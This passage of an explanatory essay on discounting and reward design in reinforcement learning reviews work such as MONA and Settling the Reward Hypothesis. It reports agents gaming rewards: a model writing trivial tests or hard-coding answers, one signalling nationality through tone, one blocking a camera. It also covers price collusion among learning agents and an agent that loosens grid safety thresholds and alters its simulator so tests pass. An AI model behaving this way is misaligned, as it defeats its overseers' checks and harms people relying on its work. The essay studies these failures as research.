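The first part holds because a finite MDP has a finite number of policies that assign one action to each state, and only these need comparing. From any given state, the value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios either agree everywhere or cross a finite number of times, so the ranking stays fixed once γ is close enough to 1 (but still below it).

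For the second part, Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula that Blackwell derived:

V = g/(1−γ) + b + e

Here g is the policy's average reward per step, b is a fixed correction for what happens early on, and e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so the policy with the larger g has the higher value once γ is close enough to 1. For the pump, always running slow has a g of 2. Always running fast earns 5 points every three steps on average (two fast steps and a repair), so its g is about 1.67. The critical discount factor is 2/3, where the best policy switched.

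Blackwell's theorem shows that one policy stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, but that policy may be a bad one. In the earlier example, where a loop gives a reward of 1 per step and a goal gives 100 once, the agent circles forever at every γ above about 0.989, so circling is Blackwell optimal.

When a higher γ does help, how high it must be depends on how long the harm is delayed, which a designer who hasn't noticed the harm can't know. Dewanto and Gallagher say that the critical value of γ is hard to find even when all the transition probabilities and rewards are known, and that it varies between environments of the same family. In one grid-navigation task, they found it to be about 0.83. When they trained agents on that task with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the discounted return of each action from experience, higher values of γ slowed learning and lower values led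 to worse policies.

Rounding error also limits how close to 1 the discount factor can usefully be. At γ = 0.99999999, a reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 100 million. Near that size, the single-precision numbers common in machine learning are 8 apart, so the value of a policy that earns one extra point at the start rounds to the same value as that of a policy that doesn't.

### Dropping γ

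The usual alternative is to maximise the average reward,

g(π) = the limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] / T as T grows

Maximising average reward per step needs no discount factor and gives distant steps the same weight as near ones. Repeating the delayed harm forever averages −99 per step and abstaining averages 0, so the agent abstains. It also refuses the earlier gamble, which gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.9 but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, because gambling forever ends in ruin and averages 0.

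Maximising average reward per step can still favour loops that give positive reward. The loop averages 1 per step, while an agent that reaches the goal and then gets nothing more averages 0. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest including the agent's return to the start in the model, as Knox and Stone did in their second grid experiment. If a round trip takes 12 steps, going for the goal then averages more than 8 per step, compared with 1 for the loop. The restart makes the difference, since it also helps a discounting agent. At γ = 0.99, it raises the value of going for the goal from 90 to about 800, compared with 100 for the loop.

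Average reward gives no weight to anything that happens only a finite number of times, a problem already noted for future generations. An agent that causes a harm of 100 at each of its first million steps and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaved perfectly from the start. If those harms raised later rewards by a thousandth of a point per step, an agent maximising average reward would strictly prefer to cause them. A discounting agent would prefer to cause them only if γ is within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

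Average reward also fails to distinguish between policies in tasks that are bound to end. If every available action carries some risk of ruin, every policy averages zero, so a policy with a one in ten risk per step ranks equally with one whose risk is one in a billion. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend a series of stricter criteria that Arthur Veinott published in 1969. These rank policies with equal averages by the correction b, then rank any that still tie by further terms of the same kind, until only Blackwell optimal policies remain. In the ruin example, b is the expected total return, so the agent chooses the smaller risk. Veinott's criteria don't prevent the million harms, because the policies in that example have different averages.

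### An agent that always waits

The earlier example, in which a single reward grows the longer the agent waits, also shows that an agent without discounting may receive no reward. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) gives a version where collecting at step k gives a reward of (k−1)/k. An agent with a deadline does best to wait until the last step, but an agent without one waits forever, because waiting one more step always increases the reward. Maximising average reward instead doesn't help, because a single reward averages out to zero over an endless future whenever it comes, so never collecting is as good as collecting at any step.

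Discounting does settle the matter. Waiting from step k to step k+1 is worthwhile if

γ × k/(k+1) > (k−1)/k, which means k < 1/√(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9 the agent still collects 3/4, but it waits until step 32 to collect at γ = 0.999 and until step 317 at γ = 0.99999. The best policy keeps changing as γ rises. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes finitely many states and a reward that grows forever needs infinitely many.

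Hutter also considers weights that depend on the date instead of the delay, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for the reward at step k. At step k, half of the remaining weight falls in the next k steps, so the agent's horizon grows as it gets older. The agent also never abandons an earlier plan. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived.

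With these weights, the agent in the delayed-harm example commits the harmful act at each of the first 55 steps and then stops permanently. If the delay is d steps, the agent stops after about d/9 acts. This is much better than repeating the act forever, but the 55 acts still lose 5,500 points and gain only 55.

### A dispute over approximation

Agents in large environments can't store a separate choice for every state. They use function approximation, usually a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states, so they can't represent every policy. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that, with this limitation, discounting fails to define a best policy in tasks that never end.

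By the usual definition, an optimal policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can represent all policies, but it may not exist among those the agent can represent. Suppose an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and can't tell them apart, so it must act the same way in both. Going left pays 1 in X and nothing in Y, and going right pays nothing in X and 1.1 in Y. At γ = 0.9:

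| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

Left is better from X and right is better from Y, so neither is optimal. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues reject counting only the starting states, because an agent in an endless task may never see them again. They prefer to weight each state by d(s), the share of time the policy spends there. An agent that starts in a state drawn from d expects the average reward g at every later step, so

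Σ d(s)V(s) = g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ)

In the example, this gives 5.0 for left and 5.5 for right. The discount factor only rescales the result, so the ranking is the same as for average reward. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

Ordinary discounted algorithms don't achieve this automatically. In another example from the same paper, an agent repeatedly chooses between 1 point immediately and 2 points five steps later. Both options take the same number of steps to return to the choice. An algorithm such as Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so when γ is below about 0.87, the agent takes the single point every time, although the other option would give it twice as many points over time.

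The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates its argument. Fixing a distribution of starting states gives every policy a single number, the J(π) of the first section, so any two policies can be compared. Dewanto and Gallagher note that policy gradient methods, a common family of discounted algorithms, already maximise this number. Naik and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to the agent's early life. That is a reason to dislike the objective, but it doesn't prove that no objective exists.

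Dewanto and Gallagher also list drawbacks of dropping γ. The discounted theory covers every finite MDP, while the simpler average-reward methods assume that the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Without discounting, solving the Bellman equation iteratively may also fail to converge. They describe ways around these problems and conclude that the average-reward approach is worth pursuing.

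### Lowering γ

Some AI safety researchers have instead proposed training agents to care only about the present. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button as a test case. Pressing it gives 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that discounts by γ per episode presses the button if γ is below 0.1. If it presses it in every episode, it loses a net 9 points per episode from the second one onwards.

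This is a delayed harm like any other, yet *Open Problems with Myopia* treats pressing as the desired result. The reason is a concern about deception, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. An agent that never gives up reward now for reward later would seem to have no motive to deceive in this way.

Even an agent with γ = 0 might refuse to press. If it believes that its predecessor reasons as it does, it expects a reward of 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does. Training an agent on immediate reward also doesn't guarantee that it will reason short-sightedly.

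Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use short-sighted training against harmful plans that take several steps. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the agent picks the action a that maximises

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The Bellman equation has γ times the expected value of the next state in place of A. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer approves of.

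Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A were exactly the future reward obtainable under the best policy, the agent would learn the optimal policy for the original objective. They offer this as evidence that the method can perform well. But if the original reward has a loophole, an agent trained with this A would again learn to exploit it. The method's protection depends on the overseer not approving of the steps that lead up to the exploit.

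Setting γ to zero also removes loops in rewards learned from people, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent receives each state's value as a reward. With γ = 0, it compares only the values of the next states, which are 97.1 for staying at the instrumental goal and 99.0 for moving on, so it no longer stays.

### Three tests of short-sighted training

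Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards. In the first task, a model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check whether they were thorough.

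After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

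The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application, with a penalty for any mention of nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

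0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored higher and still received almost no penalties for mentioning nationality, because it had learned to describe the same facts more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

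In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent got a point for every box, so it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for planning horizons of 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably.

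The source of the approval also matters. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though it still optimised one step at a time.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer, and it doesn't always reduce total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent does better only because the path with the best first reward happens to be the best overall.

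### Harm that pays at once

MONA can't stop a harmful act that needs only one step. In the programming task, a model can write good tests and then a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training than with MONA. The team discouraged it with a penalty for long programs.

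For the act that gives a reward of 1 now and −100 later, γ = 0 is the worst possible choice, because the agent counts the 1 point and ignores the later harm, however large it is. Under MONA, the overseer rather than the agent therefore has to foresee the harm and withhold more than 1 point of approval to deter the act.

Filan doubted that approval would always distinguish thorough tests from trivial ones. Trivial tests are correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones, and nothing in the first step would steer the model away from them. Lindner replied that the grading model probably gave thorough tests higher scores anyway, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. He acknowledged that the team had not tried scoring correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of MONA's success depended on thorough tests scoring higher.

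MONA can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues point to a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't check.

### Patience can keep prices high

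Some harmful behaviour is only worthwhile for a patient agent. Suppose two sellers each set a high or a low price at every step, and each earns:

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 3 | 0 |
| Own price is low | 5 | 1 |

If they meet only once, the low price is better whatever the rival does. If they meet repeatedly, each can keep its price high until the other undercuts it, and charge the low price forever after. Keeping the price high is then worth 3/(1−γ), and undercutting is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). The high price is at least as good when

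3 ≥ 5(1−γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 0.5

Buyers pay the high price at every step, and neither seller's reward includes their loss. A high γ makes this arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it. At any γ, two sellers who always charge the low price also have no reason to change, because a seller who raises its price alone earns nothing.

A temporary price war can be enough to deter undercutting. Undercutting gains 2 points at once and loses 2 at each step of the war, so two steps are enough when γ + γ² ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.62. More sellers make the arrangement harder to sustain. If n sellers share the profit equally and an undercutter takes all of it for one step, each seller needs a γ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten sellers. Frequent price changes make the arrangement easier to sustain because they shorten each step. A seller that discounts next year's profit by 5 per cent has a γ of 0.99986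 if it sets prices daily.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether learning programs discover such arrangements on their own. They let Q-learning agents that could not communicate set prices in a simulated market, using a γ of 0.95 in the main experiments. The agents usually captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Lowering γ mostly reduced the extra profit, as the theory predicts.

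*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports similar behaviour. Language models setting prices in a simulated market quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The instructions stated the goal of long-run profit in words, so a designer would have had no numerical γ to lower.

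Farquhar and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training prevents this kind of cooperation. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could outbid the other in exactly half of them. They could have taken turns winning for a penny. Agents that learned from the whole series tried such deals, and some used the size of their opening bid to signal how much they could pay. But they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, just like agents that learned from one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup and call the result inconclusive.

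### Which way γ pushes

The table uses the numbers from the worked examples. No single γ avoids the harm in all of them. Avoiding the delayed harm and the risk of ruin requires a γ above 0.99, avoiding the loop requires one below 0.989, and collusion is ruled out only below 0.5. The entry for repeated risk depends on the gamble. In double or nothing, a γ above 0.83 keeps the agent betting.

| Mechanism | Effect of raising γ | Effect of lowering γ | Range of γ that avoids the harm in the example |
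|---|---|---|---|
| Paying loop | Makes looping better than finishing once γ is high enough | Helps at first, then makes the goal too distant to matter | About 0.72 to 0.989 |
| Delayed harm | Gives the harm more weight | Gives the harm less weight | Above about 0.991 |
| Repeated risk of ruin | Makes the lost future count for more | Makes the lost future count for less | Above about 0.991 |
| Collusion | Makes high prices easier to sustain | Makes undercutting more attractive | Below 0.5 |
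| Harm left out of the reward | Gives the harm no weight, but may change the policy for other reasons | The same | None by design; the pump stops producing fumes above 2/3 only because of wear |

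## Can discounted reward express what the designer meant?

If no discount factor removes a harmful habit, the designer can change the reward instead. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that a suitable reward always exists. His reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time.

Sometimes a suitable reward exists but the designer didn't specify it. In the pump example, the designer could have subtracted the harm h caused by the fumes from the reward for running fast. In other cases, no reward on states and actions would work. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, work and play, no fixed rewards made "play once, then work" the only optimal policy.

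### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A prospect is a history (a finite sequence of observations and actions) or a lottery over histories. Some reward represents the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

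| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The self-torturer's preferences over his dial |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Maximising output while keeping average fumes under a limit |
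| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepting no risk of a death, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Doing something once and never again |

The first four axioms are the standard axioms of expected utility. They imply that every history h can be assigned a number u(h) such that the designer prefers whichever lottery over histories has the higher expected u. The designer can then reward the agent at each step with the change in u. But that reward may depend on the whole history so far, whereas the reward in an MDP depends only on the current step.

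The last axiom closes this gap. Write t·A for prospect A with the step t put in front. The axiom requires a number γ(t) such that, for every A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Rearranging shows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every A. Call this constant r(t), and the result is

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

which is a reward plus a discounted future. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so an objective with a single γ requires more than the five axioms.

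Continuity explains the earlier result that no finite penalty for ruin makes an agent refuse every risk of ruin. If a designer wants the agent to refuse every such risk, no expected sum of finite rewards can represent that preference.

A limit on expected harm can conflict with independence. Suppose running a pump slowly yields 2 litres of water and no fumes, running it fast yields 3 litres and 2 units of fumes, and the owner wants as much water as possible with expected fumes of at most 1 unit. The owner prefers slow, because fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the pump runs at all. On average, slow then yields 1 litre and no fumes, while fast yields 1.5 litres and exactly 1 unit of fumes, so the owner prefers fast. Independence forbids this reversal. A limit on the fumes in every history would avoid it but violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues conclude that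 such objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. An owner who must comply with an emissions law may reasonably reply that this definition of a goal is too narrow.

### A discount factor that changes from step to step

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier started from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy. He uses seven axioms. Four are versions of the standard ones, and the others are:

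- The agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour.
- It ranks plans for the future in the same way before and after taking an action.
- Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following it forever, as n grows.

These imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

U(s, a, Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′,Π)]

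where Γ(s,a) is a positive discount factor that depends on the state and the action.

Pitis shows what a constant γ leaves out with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can climb down one level at a time but never back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
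| From the middle path, climb down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then climb down | 70 |
| From the high path, climb down both levels at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then climb down both levels | 60 |

With a constant γ, the last four rows fix the rewards at 60 − 70γ for each step along the high path and 70 − 80γ for each step along the middle path. The middle path therefore gives 10(1 − γ) more per step, so walking it forever is worth more than walking the high path forever at every γ below 1, although the designer prefers the high path. At γ = 0.9, walking the middle path forever is worth −20 and walking the high path forever is worth −30. A variable discount factor solves the problem. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path, walking it forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

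The constant-γ agent still finds the best plan, which is to get down to the low path. Pitis proves that this is always possible. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives the right value to every action followed by optimal behaviour:

R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

A designer who can write any reward could therefore pick almost any γ and still make the right policy optimal. But the formula contains U\*, so the designer would already have to know how good every action is. And if the agent ends up with a suboptimal policy, the objective may rank the worse of two harmful habits higher, as it does with the middle and high paths.

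Γ may even exceed 1. Suppose each step on the high path has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path, from which it climbs down for a utility of 80. Trying to stay on the high path is then worth

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), which gives U = 182.5

The sum stays finite because the agent has only a half chance of staying on the path at each step, so the expected weight is multiplied by 0.6 each time. Pitis's theory lets the discount factor vary within a loop, but if the agent can repeat the loop with certainty, the factors around it must multiply to less than 1, so that the loop discounts the future overall. Otherwise, the difference between "n laps, then something else" and "laps forever" would not shrink as n grew, which would violate his last axiom.

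### Two doors and no suitable reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. In one, the agent must always move in the same direction on a grid, but any direction will do. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

A robot that visits a front door and a back door in turn, and has to lock exactly one of them, shows why the two-state task is impossible. Locking only the front door must be better than locking both, so leaving the back door unlocked must bring more reward than locking it. But locking only the back door must be better than locking neither, so locking it must bring more reward than leaving it unlocked. These requirements contradict each other, whatever the discount factor. To express the task, the reward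 for the back door would have to depend on what the robot did at the front.

A designer who doesn't mind which door is locked can choose one and reward a policy that locks it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy which picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it. Whether a reward "expresses" a task therefore depends on whether the designer needs one good policy or a correct ranking of many.

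Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

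### Sharing, caution and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. They prove that for most goals of three kinds, no such reward exists.

One kind of goal that discounted reward cannot express is one that balances several objectives in any way other than a weighted sum. Suppose an agent sends a litre of water at each step to one of two households, and the goal is to maximise the amount received by whichever household gets less. If the reward gives more weight to the first household's water, the agent always serves that household and the other gets none. If the weights are equal, sharing the water is only as good as serving one household, so no choice of weights makes sharing the better policy.

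Another kind is caution about the total return. Suppose a designer wants a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. A square root changes more than that, so taking the square root of each reward, as in the earlier gamble, does not give the square root of the total. The double-or-nothing agent avoided this problem because it received only one payment, when it cashed in. Skalse and Abate allow for such exceptions in particular environments.

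The remaining kind of goal concerns what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". A designer worried about habits might similarly want an agent never to start anything it can't stop. In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them. That list would be wrong in another environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a goal in all environments, except in trivial cases.

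### "Do this at most twice"

Many instructions about harmful repetition limit how often something may happen. Suppose an agent can press a button or wait, nothing else changes, and the designer wants two presses and no more.

With a single state, the reward for pressing is one fixed number r, and waiting gives 0. If r is positive, the agent presses forever, and if r is negative, it never presses. If r is zero, pressing twice is as good as every other plan, including pressing forever. The goal of pressing exactly twice violates temporal γ-indifference, under which putting the same steps before two options should never reverse their order. Here, a press is better than a wait at the start but worse after two presses.

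The remedy is to include the number of presses in the state:

| Presses so far | Reward for pressing | Next state after pressing | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 or more | 0 |
| 2 or more | −1 | 2 or more | 0 |

For every γ, the best policy is now to press twice and then wait forever, which gives a discounted return of 1 + γ. Three states are enough because the designer treats every press after the second the same. The reward still depends only on the current state and action, and the usual MDP theorems apply.

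The agent must be able to see the count. Suppose the designer's program counts the presses and gives these rewards, but the agent can't see the count and has no memory. At γ = 0.9, its best policy is to press at random about once every nine steps. This policy is worth about 0.56, compared with 1.9 for an agent that sees the count. It also eventually exceeds the limit with probability one.

Each counter also multiplies the number of states. Limiting each of ten actions to two uses makes the number of states 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large, because each counter can be zero, one or two. The designer can add counters only for actions that somebody thought of limiting.

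### How well do people choose rewards?

Even when a suitable reward exists, designers often fail to find it. They usually replace a reward given only for success with a more informative one and adjust it until training works. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computational experiments and a controlled study of expert practitioners. In both, they found that a reward can be overfitted, meaning that it works with the algorithm and settings used to develop it but not with others.

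The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state and set its reward accordingly. Booth and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. Suppose a designer rates the start of a task 0, the halfway point 0.6 and completion 1, and the agent returns to the start after each completion. The ratings are in the right order, but an agent that keeps finishing the task averages 1.6/3, or about 0.53 per step, while one that stays halfway gets 0.6 per step. At any γ above 2/3, an agent that maximises discounted reward will stay halfway forever.

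Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check a reward and a discount factor together before training. Someone who knows the task ranks pairs of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories. The reward and γ rank the same pairs by expected discounted return. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

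(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. Take the earlier act that gives 1 point now and a harm of 100 after 500 steps, and compare never acting, acting 100 times and acting forever. The designer ranks them in that order. At γ = 0.99 the objective reverses all three pairs, for a coefficient of −1. At γ = 0.999 the coefficient is 1. Someone who saw only trajectories shorter than 500 steps would never see the harm, and the check would not reveal the problem.

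An objective can also have a high coefficient while disagreeing seriously with the designer. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash returns 4 on average, so the objective ranks it above staying parked. If the designer would rather stay parked but agrees with every other comparison, the objective ranks five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.67, even though the remaining pair determines whether the car sets out.

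Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to select rewards that matched an expert's preferences, with and without the coefficient. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small test problem for which practitioners had previously struggled to write good rewards. With the coefficient, participants selected rewards that led to good policies 41 per cent more often and reported a mental workload lower by a factor of 1.5. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. These differences were statistically significant, but the group was small, and selecting a reward is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned the weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft; six saw the coefficient and five did not. With groups this small, only a large effect would be easy to detect.

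### How much must a safe reward contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that nobody could supply enough information to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent in a complex world. Their argument covers objectives that depend only on outcomes. An outcome can be a whole trajectory of observations, so the argument also applies to a discounted sum of rewards for those observations.

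A designer has a true reward for every outcome and gives the agent a proxy. The agent knows the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the expected true reward of this policy with two baselines. The first is the best a policy can do if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a proxy unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume the second is much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

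Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D compares the threshold with the arbitrary-purpose baseline and grows as that baseline approaches zero. The factor 1/p arises because one known safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

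Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could correct either fault after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance. They estimate that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

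This estimate is probably too high, because identifying some safe outcome takes far less information than describing one in full. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and p is one in a million. If the lower baseline, including an allowance for its spread, is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits and the theorem requires 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Even if that baseline is 10⁻³⁰⁰, the requirement is only about 62 megabytes. These are minimum requirements, so meeting them wouldn't guarantee that such a proxy is safe, but they are not prohibitive.

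The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same true reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny. But if people's values divide outcomes into a few broad groups that are easy to reach, 1/p might be only 10 or so. The argument therefore depends largely on how well a reward learned from some outcomes applies to others. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this to future work.

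Choosing a better γ contributes almost nothing to the required information. Picking one of a thousand possible values conveys at most about 10 bits.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, weakly optimising some proxy with very little information does better than the harmless baseline. Designers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by stopping training early. The minimum number of bits applies only to an agent that maximises its proxy without limit, and neither result establishes how a model behaves after training.

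### Limits, memory and approval

Designers can also supplement the reward or replace part of it, for example with a hard constraint that removes an action altogether. "Never press" then holds at every γ, however large the reward for pressing. But "at most twice" still needs a counter to determine when pressing becomes unavailable. If every action carries some risk of harm, a ban on any such risk may leave the agent with no permitted action.

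A softer method is to charge a cost for each violation and limit the expected discounted cost. Skalse and Abate note that algorithms for constrained problems already exist, even though an ordinary reward usually can't express them. Discounting the cost creates a new problem, though, because late violations hardly count. Suppose every press gives a reward of 1 and costs 1, γ is 0.99 for both, and the discounted cost may not exceed 2:

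| Plan | Total presses | Discounted reward and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Press at the first two steps, then stop | 2 | 1.99 |
| Wait 390 steps, then press at every step | Unlimited | 1.98 |
| Press at random, on average once in 50 steps, forever | Unlimited | 2.00 |

All three plans satisfy the constraint. No plan with at most two presses is worth more than 1.99, so the best plan under the constraint exceeds the designer's intended limit of two presses. The problem is worse if the reward has a higher discount factor than the cost. With γ = 0.999 for the reward, waiting 390 steps and then pressing forever is worth about 677.

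Limiting the expected undiscounted cost rules out endless pressing, since even a small chance of it would make the expected cost infinite. But a limit of 2 still permits a 1 per cent chance of 200 presses. Limiting the long-run average cost is weaker still, because any finite number of presses averages out to zero.

Rewards that depend on history can express "at most twice" exactly, using a counter like the one above. They don't discourage a harmful action that the designer didn't think to count. If a third press brought some other benefit, the penalty would also have to be large enough to outweigh it.

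Human approval can cover harms that nobody listed beforehand. In MONA, for instance, an overseer's approval replaces the agent's own estimate of future reward. But an overseer can reject an action because it is the third of its kind only if they know about the first two. The annotators who judged 1.7-second clips of Atari games could not have counted actions outside those clips.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep updating the reward while the agent acts, a case their theorems don't cover. This can limit repeated harm, because the designer may notice it early and penalise every later repetition. It works less well when the harm is delayed. If each harm arrives 500 steps after the action that causes it, the agent has already acted 500 times when the first harm appears, and changing the reward then can't prevent the harm those actions have yet to cause.
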